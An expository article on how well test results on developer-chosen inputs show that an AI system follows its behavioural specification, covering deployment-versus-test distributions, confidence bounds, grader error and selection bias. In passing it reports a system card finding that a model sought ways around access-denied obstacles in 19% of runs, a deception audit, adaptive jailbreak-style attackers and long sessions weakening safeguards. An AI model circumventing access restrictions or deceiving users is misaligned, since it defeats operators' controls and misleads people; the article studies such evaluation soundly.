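# What tests on developer-chosen inputs show about whether an AI system follows its behavioural specification

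## What is inferred when a system passes its tests?

A behavioural specification is a written statement of what an AI system must or must not do, against which a person or a program can judge each response. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are well-known examples, but a specification can also be a single rule that a company writes for its own assistant. Developers test their systems against these specifications and often publish the result as one percentage. Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, wants developers to publish more of these figures but warns that a number such as 95% adherence might not be meaningful. Much of the difficulty is that developers choose the test inputs, while the people who rely on the result care about the inputs that users will send.

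### From a verdict to a rate

Every such percentage is calculated from verdicts, which are judgements by a person or a grading model that a response passes or fails the specification. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's test set of 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec. Language models helped to write the conversations, and at least one researcher reviewed each. A grading model scores every response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as compliant. Compliance rates ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. *SpecEval* (2025) automated the whole process for 16 models, with one model writing the prompts, a second answering and a third judging. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Claude's Constitution.

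A failure rate is the share of inputs, under a stated distribution of inputs, on which the system breaks the specification. The compliance rate is one minus that. "Under a stated distribution" is the part that people drop, and two distributions are in play. The deployment distribution, P, is how often each kind of input occurs in real use. The test distribution, Q, is how often each kind occurs in the tests, or would if someone repeated the test procedure. Write $f(x)$ for the probability that the system's response to input $x$ fails (a language model can answer the same input differently on different occasions). Then the two failure rates are

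$$R_P = \sum_x P(x)\,f(x), \qquad R_Q = \sum_x Q(x)\,f(x).$$

The system, and so $f$, is the same in both. Only the weights differ, and test results estimate $R_Q$.

Guo and Wolfe advise readers not to take the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores are not weighted by importance or real-world use. A clause that matters in every conversation can count as much as one that matters once a year. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the general point that a harm rate depends on the method of eliciting failures, the scoring rule and the sampling, as well as on the model.

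### An assistant that must never recommend a dose

In an invented example, a company runs a general-purpose assistant under one rule: it must never recommend a personal medication dose. The inputs in real use fall into three strata, or non-overlapping kinds. Ordinary requests have nothing to do with medicine. In open medical requests, the user asks plainly about a drug or a symptom. In disguised medical requests, the user wants a dose but hides the question in something else, such as a short story whose hero has the user's age, weight and prescription.

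The company's staff write 1,000 test inputs. They lean heavily towards medicine, because they expect trouble there.

| Kind of request | Share of real use (P) | Tests | Share of tests (Q) | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 200 | 20% | 0 |
| Open medical | 9.9% | 700 | 70% | 7 |
| Disguised medical | 0.1% | 100 | 10% | 5 |
| All | 100% | 1,000 | 100% | 12 |

Twelve failures in 1,000 tests give a raw failure rate of 1.2%. People picked the test inputs by judgement, so no request in real use had a known probability of being included.

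### Three things "compliant" can mean

Suppose the company announces that its assistant follows the specification. The sentence could express any of three claims, and they call for different evidence.

One inference is that the failure rate in real use, $R_P$, is below a stated limit, such as one in a thousand. This *rate claim* is about an average over P. The most direct evidence for it is a random sample of real requests, which gives an upper confidence bound on the rate.

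A system can satisfy the rate claim and still fail one group of users every time. If a stratum makes up a share $w$ of real use and the system fails on it at rate $r$, that stratum adds $wr$ to the total failure rate. A limit $L$ on the total therefore guarantees only that $r$ is at most $L/w$. With a limit of one in a thousand, the failure rate on open medical requests cannot exceed about 1%. For disguised medical requests, $L/w$ is 100%, so the system could fail on all of them and still meet the limit.

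A *stratum claim* closes that gap. This is the claim that no sizeable kind of input has a high failure rate, and it must specify what share counts as sizeable and what rate counts as high. To support it, a developer divides use into strata and runs enough representative tests in each. The number needed depends on the failure rate the developer wants to rule out, and hardly at all on how common the stratum is. The weak point is the division, which may not separate out the inputs that fail often. For example, the failure rate may be low across open medical requests but high for questions about infants. Chan mentions extremely long chat sessions, which can weaken a model's safeguards and which evaluations can miss. A tester who hasn't thought to divide use by session length will have no stratum for them.

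Read literally, the word "never" in the company's rule makes compliance a *universal claim*, meaning that no input causes a failure. No finite number of passes can establish this for a system that accepts free text. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, looks for worst-case assurance in constraints on the system's architecture, guarantees from training, inspection of its internals and monitoring after release, rather than in input-output testing. The claim is easier to disprove. Kaur compares how much a failure and a clean result each reveal about whether any elicitation can make a system produce a harmful output. If a testing procedure raises a false alarm with probability ε, one reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the system can fail by 1/ε, or a hundredfold for a false-alarm rate of 1%. When failures are rare, a clean result barely changes those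 odds, however many tests went into it.

### Why passes on Q set no limit on failures under P

Test results alone can't settle the rate claim, even though it seems like the one that testing should settle. They need support from outside the tests, as a simple construction shows.

Two imaginary assistants, A and B, differ only on medical requests that come late in a very long conversation. A never recommends a dose, while B recommends one on every such request. If these requests make up 5% of real use and all the test inputs are short, A and B behave identically on every test and both pass, however many tests the developer runs. In real use, A never fails, but B fails on 5% of requests.

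A system that failed throughout the untested region would still have passed if that region had made up 60% of real use instead of 5%. A perfect score on inputs from Q is compatible with any failure rate under P up to the share of real use that the tests leave out, and the test results give no information about how large that share is.

Nor does it help much if the tests wander into the bad region now and then. Let the region have share ε under Q and a larger share δ under P. Assistant B passes $n$ independent tests with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. If one test input in 10,000 falls in the region, B gets through 1,000 tests without a failure about 90% of the time, and the developer would need some 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of hitting the region even once. Srivastava proves a general version. Whatever method turns $m$ test results into an estimate of risk in deployment, its expected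 error on the worse-handled of the two systems is at least

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m,$$

where $L$ now stands for the difference in failure rate between the two regions (here 1). For B and 1,000 tests this comes to about 1.1 percentage points. That is a conservative figure, and it is already eleven times the one-in-a-thousand limit that the company might want to demonstrate. Nothing here requires a system that hides its faults. One of Srivastava's illustrations is a self-driving car whose test drives included almost no snow and whose buyer lives where it snows all winter.

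Statisticians call this a failure of identification. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (Sosa and Betancourt, 2026) shows that if two states of the world produce the same distribution of observations but differ in the quantity of interest, no estimator can converge on the right answer in both. Neither more data of the same kind nor more computing power can help. The paper also lists remedies, which can be applied to the assistant. The developer can change the design by testing long conversations, adopt a stronger assumption, such as that conversation length makes no difference, bring in outside evidence, such as logs from an earlier version, or limit the claim to short conversations. If none of these is possible, it can report a range. For example, if the tested region is known to be free of failures and the untested region makes up 5% of use, the overall failure rate is between 0% and 5%.

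The assumption about conversation length is a linking assumption, a stated claim about how behaviour on the test inputs relates to behaviour in deployment. The simplest linking assumption is that the test inputs can be treated as a random sample of real use. A weaker one is that within each stratum the system fails at the same rate in tests as in deployment, so testers can reweight the results to match real use.

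B is contrived, since training does not usually produce a system that is flawless on some inputs and fails badly on similar ones. An assistant that has declined several hundred requests for a dose will probably decline the next one. But that prediction relies on a linking assumption about how trained models generalise, which is often reasonable and sometimes badly wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document on testing that accompanied the model's release, describes two tests of roughly the same rule, that the model should respect restrictions it encounters. In one, a second model had just refused to let Astra run a command, and Astra never tried to get round the refusal. In the other, the working environment presented an obstacle such as an access-denied error, and Astra looked for a way around it in 19% of runs. A developer who ran only the first test would have seen no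 failures. OpenAI concludes only that seeing no failures in these tests does not establish that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere.

### What a larger test set buys

More tests give a better estimate of $R_Q$. In *ASSERT*, an account of a Microsoft pipeline for auditing AI systems, Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) explain what such an estimate describes. They write that interpreting an audit requires knowing its population of interest (the set or distribution of cases that the measurement is meant to describe) and its estimand (the quantity to estimate over that population). In their audit of GPT-5.5 for deception, the population is the distribution of transcripts that the audit itself generates. A language model plays the user in 120 conversations, divided equally among four kinds of situation, and 82% of the transcripts are compliant. The 82% describes conversations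 generated by this procedure, with this simulated user and this mix of situations.

Sampling error on 120 transcripts is about six percentage points either way at 90% confidence. With 12,000 independent transcripts it would shrink to roughly half a point, but the auditors would still not know how often GPT-5.5 deceives actual customers. The rate was 77% where the user began from a false premise and 87% in conversations about accountability, where the user asks for something official, so the overall rate depends on the mix of conversations the auditors chose. Using a different model as the simulated user raised it above 90%. Extending the rate to deployment traffic requires what Fogliato and colleagues call "a sampling or bridging argument", and a bridging argument rests on a premise called a linking assumption. Even the narrower interval may overstate the audit's precision, since test cases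 written from one template tend to resemble each other and so provide less information than the same number of independent cases.

The choice of judge adds further uncertainty. On identical transcripts, the compliance rate ranged from 80% to 95% depending on which model judged them, and testing more inputs does not remove that disagreement.

Kaur lists three requirements for inferring behaviour in deployment from test results: enough tests to tell a difference from noise, test inputs that represent real use, and robustness beyond the particular prompts in the set. Adding more inputs of the same kind helps only with the first requirement.

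### How inputs come to be chosen

Which linking assumption is believable depends on how the test inputs were chosen. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the industry's test suites as a mix of synthetic, handwritten and production prompts that developers select for being difficult, severe or adversarial. They note that developers use these suites both to stress-test a model and to estimate how often it will misbehave after release, but that the results may correlate poorly with behaviour in deployment.

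Some inputs are in the test set because they were easy to get. Guo and Wolfe's prompts mostly show simple, everyday situations, and Fogliato and colleagues caution that a model that writes test cases may over-represent the scenarios it constructs most easily. Selecting inputs this way can raise or lower the measured failure rate, and nobody can tell which without examining some real use.

Developers choose other inputs because they are hard. OpenAI built one of Astra's main safety benchmarks around production conversations in which its existing models were not yet responding well, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The contents page of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) makes the same distinction between Q and P, with separate headings for "Challenging Prompts" and "Representative Prompts". The failure rate in real use can still be higher than the rate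 on hard prompts, as it is for Assistant B. Prompts that earlier models handled badly show where those models were weak, and a new model can be weak somewhere else.

In adaptive testing, earlier results decide the next input or when to stop. Some of the attackers OpenAI used against Astra read the model's answers and adjusted their approach over several turns. With a budget of $n$ attempts, the model succeeded only if it withstood all $n$. Because the attacker adapts to the answers, two models that face the same attacker receive different inputs, so Q depends on the system as well as on the tester. Adaptive search finds failures quickly when they follow a pattern but helps little when they don't. Srivastava constructs a case in which a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs fail and these are scattered without visible order. In that case, $m$ queries find a failure with probability at most $m\varepsilon$,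 however the tester picks them.

Finally, a developer may keep only the inputs or runs that give good results. Fortune (2026) describes re-running evaluations under different conditions to maximise scores as a known practice in the AI industry. A figure chosen this way may not be a valid estimate even of the failure rate under Q, as it would be if the developer had chosen inputs only for their convenience or difficulty.

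## What would the results show if the inputs were random?

Suppose the company uses a random number generator to draw 1,000 requests from all those that users sent to the assistant last month, then runs the assistant on them. (A new system has no past requests, so its developer would have to use an earlier system's.) Q now equals P, so the tests estimate the failure rate in real use without a linking assumption. If the verdicts are also correct, the only remaining error comes from the random draw, and statisticians can put a limit on it.

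### Counting failures in a random sample

Let $p$ be the failure rate in real use. Each independently drawn request passes with probability $1-p$, so all $n$ pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. After a run without failures, the upper confidence bound is the rate at which so clean a run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

Zero failures in 200 requests give an upper bound of 1.49% on the failure rate, and zero in 520 give 0.57%. If the true rate were above the bound, the company would have seen at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The 95% describes the method, which gives a bound below the true rate in at most one repetition in twenty. It is not the probability that this assistant's rate lies below the bound, which the company would also need a prior to calculate.

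The bound is about $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It gives 1.5% for 200 requests and 0.58% for 520.

A developer can use the same equation to plan how many tests to run. Excluding a failure rate of 1% requires $0.99^n$ to be no more than 0.05. That takes 299 clean tests, which give 0.0495, while 298 give 0.05004. Excluding a rate of one in a thousand takes 2,995. These numbers are the same whether the service receives ten thousand requests a month or ten billion, provided the tested requests are chosen at random.

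When there are failures, the usual tool is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which applies the same reasoning from both sides. For $k$ failures in $n$ tests, the upper end $p_U$ is the rate at which $k$ or fewer failures would have a probability of 2.5%, and the lower end $p_L$ is the rate at which $k$ or more would:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{n-i}=0.025, \qquad \sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p_L^{\,i}(1-p_L)^{n-i}=0.025.$$

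The company's hand-picked tests produced 12 failures in 1,000. If a random sample had produced the same count, the confidence interval for the failure rate would run from 0.62% to 2.09%, so the company could not claim to meet a limit of one in a thousand. A developer who wants to exclude a 1% failure rate needs 299 tests if none fail, but 473 if the plan allows for one failure.

A random sample gives the best evidence of how often the system breaks its specification across all use, but poor evidence of how it handles a rare type of request. Disguised medical requests make up 0.1% of use, so 1,000 random requests contain one of them on average, and 37% of such samples contain none. Collecting 299 disguised requests would take roughly 299,000 random draws, which gave staff a reason to favour medical requests when choosing inputs.

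### Where clean results stop being informative

There is always an upper bound, but it may be too high to be useful. Kaur, who works at APIsec Research Labs, the research arm of a security firm, calculates the point at which a clean result is no longer very informative. The firm has a commercial interest in what counts as adequate testing, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

The calculation compares two hypotheses: the failure rate is $p$, or it is half that. A run of $n$ clean tests multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by

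$$\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^{n} \approx e^{-np/2}.$$

When $np$ is small this is close to 1, and the clean run has changed almost nothing. For a rate of one in a thousand and the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, the factor is 0.77. The number of clean tests needed for a given effect grows in proportion as failures become rarer:

| Failure rate in question | Clean tests to exclude it at 95% confidence | Clean tests to halve its odds | Clean tests to cut its odds tenfold |
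|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 138 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 13,862 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 138,629 | 460,514 |

A developer with a fixed budget can read the formula the other way. If it can afford at most 100,000 independent tests, a clean result can't even halve the odds of a failure rate below about one in 72,000. For failures that may be rarer than that, Kaur thinks developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and bring other kinds of evidence. (The boundary is lower for a procedure that separates safe systems from unsafe ones more sharply than a fixed list of prompts does.)

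How far the odds should move depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe system is a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one would need a clean result to cut the odds that the system is unsafe a hundredfold. That takes 915 tests for a failure rate of 1% and 92,097 for a rate of 0.01%.

Kaur also argues against dismissing benchmarks. With 520 prompts, finding no failures is stronger evidence than finding one whenever the higher of the two rates being compared is above about 0.13%. This is correct but easy to misread, because the two results don't always favour different rates. If the higher rate is 1%, it predicts about five failures in 520 tests, so finding only one also favours the lower rate. Only when the higher rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27% do the two results favour different rates and the absence of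 failures provide the stronger evidence.

Comparing two systems takes more tests than bounding the failure rate of one. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference. Kaur simulated eight well-known safety suites to estimate how often each would detect a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, the kind of improvement developers announce. Power ranged from 15% for the smallest suite (250 prompts) to 59% for the largest (2,100), and was 23% for AdvBench. A developer would need about 3,700 prompts per system to reach the conventional 80%. Excluding a 1% failure rate for one system takes only 299 prompts, which seven of the eight suites have. When failures are common, at around 8%, half of the suites also have enough power to compare two systems.

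These figures come from the suites' sizes and from failure rates that Kaur assumed, so they don't rank the suites by quality. One of the eight suites measures whether models refuse harmless requests, and another is a multiple-choice quiz. All of the calculations also assume that the prompts were drawn independently at random, which isn't true of a published list.

### Similar prompts and repeated responses

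Test results may not be independent even when the inputs are selected without bias. Prompts from one template that differ only in the drug or the user's age tend to pass or fail together, as do forty logged requests from one user.

To see how much this costs, take a cluster of $m$ tests, each with variance $\sigma^2$, and let ρ be the correlation between any two verdicts within the cluster. The variance of their sum is $m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2$, against $m\sigma^2$ for independent tests. The ratio of the two is the design effect:

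$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

Dividing the number of tests by the design effect gives a rough effective sample size. Suppose the staff write 300 prompts from 30 templates, ten to a template, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is then 1.9, and the effective sample size is about 158. If no test fails, the bound is roughly 1.9%, instead of the 1.0% that 300 independent prompts would give. With 25 prompts to a template, the design effect would be 3.4. If ρ were 1, all the prompts from a template would count as a single test.

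The effective sample size is an approximation. Kaur recommends using a model that represents the correlation directly, such as the standard beta-binomial distribution, rather than putting the effective sample size into the Clopper-Pearson formula. If no test failed, the results can't show whether failures cluster, so the developer has to get ρ from earlier tests or assume a cautious value.

Repeated responses to one prompt are an extreme case. Developers often run each prompt several times, which pins down $f(x)$, the probability of failure on that input, but doesn't bring in any new inputs. With $M$ randomly drawn prompts and $s$ responses to each, the variance of the estimated failure rate is

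$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}[f(x)]}{M} + \frac{\operatorname{E}[f(x)(1-f(x))]}{Ms}.$$

Collecting more responses per prompt shrinks the second term towards zero but does not change the first. A hundred responses to each of ten prompts give a thousand verdicts, but those verdicts still cover only ten prompts.

Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. Anthropic ran 328 held-out prompts five times each and reported that on four of them the model gave a response that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with an interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive individual responses, but the published figures don't show how many of the 1,640 responses scored this way. The rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24%, if each of the four prompts produced one such response, to 1.2%, if each produced five.

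Running a prompt only once can hide failures, because a model that fails one time in ten will usually look fine. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, repeatedly sampled responses to about 90 prompts from a public safety benchmark at several levels of randomness. Models that scored similarly on the usual few responses per prompt had substantially different failure rates under repeated sampling. Broadwater treats each response as an independent trial and acknowledges that this approximation may make the intervals too narrow. When the claim is about real use and the number of responses is fixed, it is usually best to collect one response to each of many new random prompts, which estimates the failure rate per response directly. Repeating a prompt is useful for investigating why that prompt fails.

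### Very low failure rates

Engineers ran into the limits of testing long before language models existed. Some flight-control software in civil aviation must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated how long it would take to show by testing that software meets this standard. Software that just meets it runs for about ten billion hours on average before it fails. A tester would wait over a million years on average to see one copy fail, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

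They also considered a more promising method, fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating from the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to under 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

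Butler and Finelli's analysis has an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs. The testing time depends on how often inputs arrive in service and how quickly a tester can run them. A system that gets one input a month, each of which takes a tenth of a second to test, could be shown to meet the standard in 16 days. Butler and Finelli set this case aside because flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second. A chat assistant also receives many inputs, but its requirement can be a failure rate per request instead of per hour, and its developer can run thousands of copies at once. By the rule of three, excluding a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million random requests without a failure, which is a lot of computing but feasible.

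In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini reached a conclusion similar to Butler and Finelli's by examining the kinds of evidence a developer might offer, including testing, records of bug repair, redundant design and good engineering practice. Each kind had limits, and even combined they fell orders of magnitude short of the reliability some real applications required. People later cited the paper for a fixed limit on the reliability that can be demonstrated, often a failure probability of one in 10,000 or 100,000 per use. In their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that they had never proposed one. The reliability a developer can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence available, and it changes with technology.

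They thought the basic message still held, but that doubts about the test oracle (whatever decides if an output is right) had become more important because cheap computing had made very long test runs feasible. An AI developer with three million responses to judge is in this position. No team of people will read them all, so the oracle is usually another language model.

### When the grader makes mistakes

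Suppose the assistant's true failure rate is 0.1%, and the company's grading model catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good responses. In a million responses, the grader would flag 900 of the 1,000 failures and 9,990 of the 999,000 good responses. The company would measure a failure rate of 1.09%, almost eleven times the true rate, and only one in twelve flagged responses would be a real failure. Running more tests would not correct this error, because the measured rate would only get closer to 1.09%.

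In general, if the grader catches a share $s$ of failures (its sensitivity) and falsely flags a share $a$ of good responses, the reported rate $A$ and the true rate $p$ have a simple relation, which a developer can solve for $p$:

$$A = s\,p + a\,(1-p) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = \frac{A-a}{s-a}.$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Here it gives (1.089% − 1%) / 0.89, or 0.1%, which is the true rate. But the estimate depends on a small difference between two larger numbers. If the grader's real false-alarm rate were 1.1% and the company believed it was 1%, the corrected failure rate would be 0.21%, about twice the true rate. If the real false-alarm rate were 0.9%, the corrected failure rate would be slightly below zero.

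The company has to estimate $s$ and $a$ by having people label some responses that the grader has also judged. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty from both these labelled responses and the tests. In the paper's simulations, with 1,000 test responses and 200 human labels, intervals computed from raw grader verdicts hardly ever contained the true value, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

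They also compare a corrected grader with using the same human labels for direct evaluation. The corrected grader does best when passes and failures are about equally common. By their formula, a grader that is right 99% of the time on both good and bad responses gives a more precise estimate than direct evaluation only if the failure rate is above about 1%. Even a grader this accurate therefore offers no advantage for demonstrating a very low failure rate.

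In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) test whether a failure rate is below a limit, which is what the company needs to show. They calculate the failure rate that the grader would report if the true rate were exactly at the limit (1.089% for a limit of one in a thousand and the grader above), then subtract a safety margin for sampling and calibration error. The system passes if its reported rate is below the resulting threshold. The method keeps the risk of passing a bad system near its stated level, but their experiments show that having to estimate the grader's error rates greatly reduces the test's power. In the company's case, even with unlimited graded responses, people would have to label more than 33,000 good responses before a flawless assistant had an even chance of passing. If people instead judged 2,995 random responses and found no failures, the company could show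 that the failure rate is below the limit without using a grader.

Large calibration sets are rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares human and AI peer reviews, applies the correction carefully. GPT-5.4 judged whether two reviewers' comments made a similar point, and the confidence intervals were computed by resampling whole papers so that comments on the same paper weren't treated as independent evidence. The model wrongly matched 3 of the 94 dissimilar pairs in the calibration set, a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. With so few pairs, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.7% to 9%. That may be precise enough to estimate how often reviewers agree, but uncertainty that large would hide a failure rate of one in a thousand.

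A sensible compromise is to have people check every response that the grader flags. This removes the false alarms and, for 10,000 responses from the invented assistant, means reading about 109. It doesn't catch the failures that the grader misses, and there can be many. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their company's agent for ordering food and drink. The automated check flagged none of 100 test conversations, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. With $s$ and $a$ both at zero, the correction divides zero by zero and cannot recover the true rate. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the grading model wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. The check missed defects partly because the scoring form had no category for most of these problems, and the pass-or-fail result did not depend on the scores anyway.

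### What counts as a failure

The correction assumes that each response has a true verdict, which the grader sometimes gets wrong. For many rules, that assumption is doubtful. Suppose the assistant writes that adults usually take 400 mg and that the user should check with a pharmacist. Two careful people could disagree about whether it has recommended a personal dose, and the failure rate will depend on whose reading the company adopts.

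In their audit of GPT-5.5 for deception, Fogliato and colleagues changed only how much evidence the grader needed before it flagged a transcript. On the same transcripts, the compliance rate rose from about 80% when any plausible evidence was enough to over 90% when the evidence had to be unambiguous. With GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 as graders, the overall rates were two points apart, but the two models gave different verdicts on 26 of the 120 transcripts. At least one of them flagged 36 transcripts, and both flagged 10 of those. When the auditors tested both models and had each grade the results, each model ranked itself first.

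The compliance rate also depends on the number of criteria. In this audit, a transcript fails if it breaks any one of ten criteria. If a grader wrongly failed 1% of good transcripts on each criterion, and these errors were independent, it would fail 9.6% of good transcripts. A developer who splits one criterion into several can therefore lower the compliance rate without changing the system. Fogliato and colleagues note that real errors are unlikely to be independent, so the exact figure will differ.

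### Grader error on hard and ordinary prompts

Developers usually calibrate a grader on difficult prompts, because those produce enough failures to measure what fraction of them it detects. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction still works when failures are much more common in the calibration set than in the tests. This is an advantage over several rival methods, but it depends on $s$ and $a$ being the same in both sets.

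The spectrum effect in medical testing is a reason to doubt that. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains how it arises. Most diseases are a matter of degree, and a diagnostic test makes most of its mistakes on people near the dividing line between having the disease and not having it. Its error rates therefore depend on how many of the people tested are near that line, which varies between a hospital clinic and the general population. A test developed among high-risk patients will typically catch a smaller share of cases and raise fewer false alarms among healthy people when doctors use it for general screening.

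The same probably happens with graders. Hard medical prompts draw out many borderline answers like the one about 400 mg. Most ordinary requests are about spreadsheets or holiday plans, and even a poor grader would rarely mistake anything in the replies for a dose. Suppose the grader's false-alarm rate is 1% on the hard prompts and 0.1% in ordinary use. With a true failure rate of 0.1%, it flags 0.19% of ordinary replies. The company subtracts the 1% that it measured on hard prompts, gets a negative number and reports a failure rate of zero. Measuring sensitivity on hard prompts can also make the corrected rate too low. If failures on those prompts are blatant and those in ordinary use are subtle, the grader misses more of the ordinary failures than the company thinks.

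There is good evidence that graders' error rates vary, but less evidence on this comparison. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing the style of responses could raise the rate at which a safety grader missed harmful ones by up to 24 percentage points. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares graders with 6,642 human labels and finds that their accuracy varies with the attack, the model and the topic, and is on average little better than chance. That average comes from a difficult sample, because people labelled only responses that another grader had already flagged.

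Error rates also depend on which system is being graded. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), Fiedler had language models grade two other models' answers to exam questions. One grader's value of $s-a$, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one, was 0.38 for one model's biology answers and 0.09 for the other's. The correction divides any mistake in the assumed error rates by this number, so the mistake grows more when the grader is weak. When Fiedler estimated the error rates on one model and used them to correct both models' scores, the comparison could favour the wrong model with high confidence.

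Usher-Smith and colleagues advise researchers to evaluate a test in the population where doctors will use it. For the company, that means having people label a random sample of the assistant's answers to ordinary requests. The work is tedious because nearly all of those answers will be fine, but even one false alarm per thousand good answers would nearly double the reported failure rate.

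## How wrong can a non-random set of tests be?

Suppose the company takes its 1,000 test conversations from last month's logs, but staff pick them by judgement rather than at random. The failure rate in the tests will then differ from the rate in the logs by an amount that the formulas for random samples do not account for. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, Meng (2018) derived an exact formula for this difference. The derivation takes a few lines of algebra, and the formula holds for any method of selection.

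### An exact formula for the error

Number the logged conversations from 1 to $N$. Let $Y_j$ be 1 if the assistant fails in conversation $j$ and 0 if it passes, and let $I_j$ be 1 if staff pick that conversation for testing and 0 if they don't. They pick $n$ in all. The failure rate in the tests is the total of $I_jY_j$ divided by the total of $I_j$. Dividing both totals by $N$ turns them into averages over the whole log (written with a bar), so the error is

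$$\bar Y_n-\bar Y_N=\frac{\overline{IY}}{\bar I}-\bar Y_N=\frac{\overline{IY}-\bar I\,\bar Y_N}{\bar I}=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(I,Y)}{n/N}.$$

A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. Since $I$ equals 1 for a share $n/N$ of conversations, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{(n/N)(1-n/N)}$. Substituting this gives Meng's identity:

$$\bar Y_n-\bar Y_N=\rho\times\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}}\times\sigma_Y.$$

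Here ρ is the correlation between being picked and failing, not the earlier correlation between verdicts in a cluster. It is positive if staff tend to pick conversations that go wrong, which makes the measured failure rate too high, and negative if they tend to miss them. The square root depends only on the share of the log they test, growing as that share shrinks and reaching zero if they test everything. The standard deviation $\sigma_Y$ measures how much outcomes vary between conversations. For a failure rate $p$ it is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is zero if the system always passes or always fails, so the measured rate then has no error.

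If the verdicts are correct, the identity holds however the conversations were selected, because it only rewrites the definition of the error. For the same reason, the company can't use the identity alone to work out how large its error is. Every tested conversation has $I=1$, so the test results alone contain no direct information about how being picked relates to failing.

Random selection works by keeping ρ tiny. Under simple random sampling the average of $\rho^2$ is $1/(N-1)$, so for 10 million conversations ρ is typically about 0.0003 in size. It shrinks with $N$ just fast enough to cancel the $N$ under the square root, which is why the size of the service did not affect the number of random tests needed. Choosing tests by judgement does not keep ρ small in this way. The error is $\rho\sqrt{N-1}$ times the standard error of a random sample of the same size, so a given ρ produces a larger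 error in a larger population.

Meng converts this into an effective sample size, the number of random draws that would give the same mean squared error:

$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx\frac{n}{N-n}\times\frac{1}{\rho^2}.$$

With ρ at 0.05, data on half the population are worth about 400 random draws, even if half the population is 115 million people.

### The 2016 election

Meng estimated ρ for the 2016 US presidential election by comparing answers to a large online survey, the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, with the official result in each state. For support for Donald Trump, ρ was about −0.005. Meng then imagined pooling all the polls from the last weeks of the campaign, which at a rough guess had reached 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. With ρ at −0.005, those 2.3 million answers estimate Trump's share about as well as 400 random ones. The margin of error is five percentage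 points, compared with 0.06 for a random sample of 2.3 million. In an evenly split electorate, a small difference in response rates is enough to produce this ρ, such as 0.95% among Trump's supporters and 1.05% among everyone else.

In the survey, the usual 95% intervals for Trump's share contained the true result only in Hawaii, Vermont and Washington DC, which all have few voters. For Hillary Clinton's share, where ρ was close to zero on average, the intervals contained the true result in 26 of 51 places, which is still poor but much better, even though the respondents were the same people. How good a sample is therefore depends on the question, and a set of conversations that gives a fair failure rate for one clause of a specification may give a badly wrong one for another.

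### A thousand clean tests

Suppose 10 million logged conversations have a true failure rate of 1%, and all 1,000 conversations the staff pick are passes. The error is minus one percentage point, $\sigma_Y$ is 0.0995 and the square root is almost exactly 100, so ρ is about −0.001, which would ordinarily be considered negligible. A random draw of 1,000 would contain no failures only about once in 23,000 attempts, but staff who habitually pick conversations that are less likely to fail could get the same result every month.

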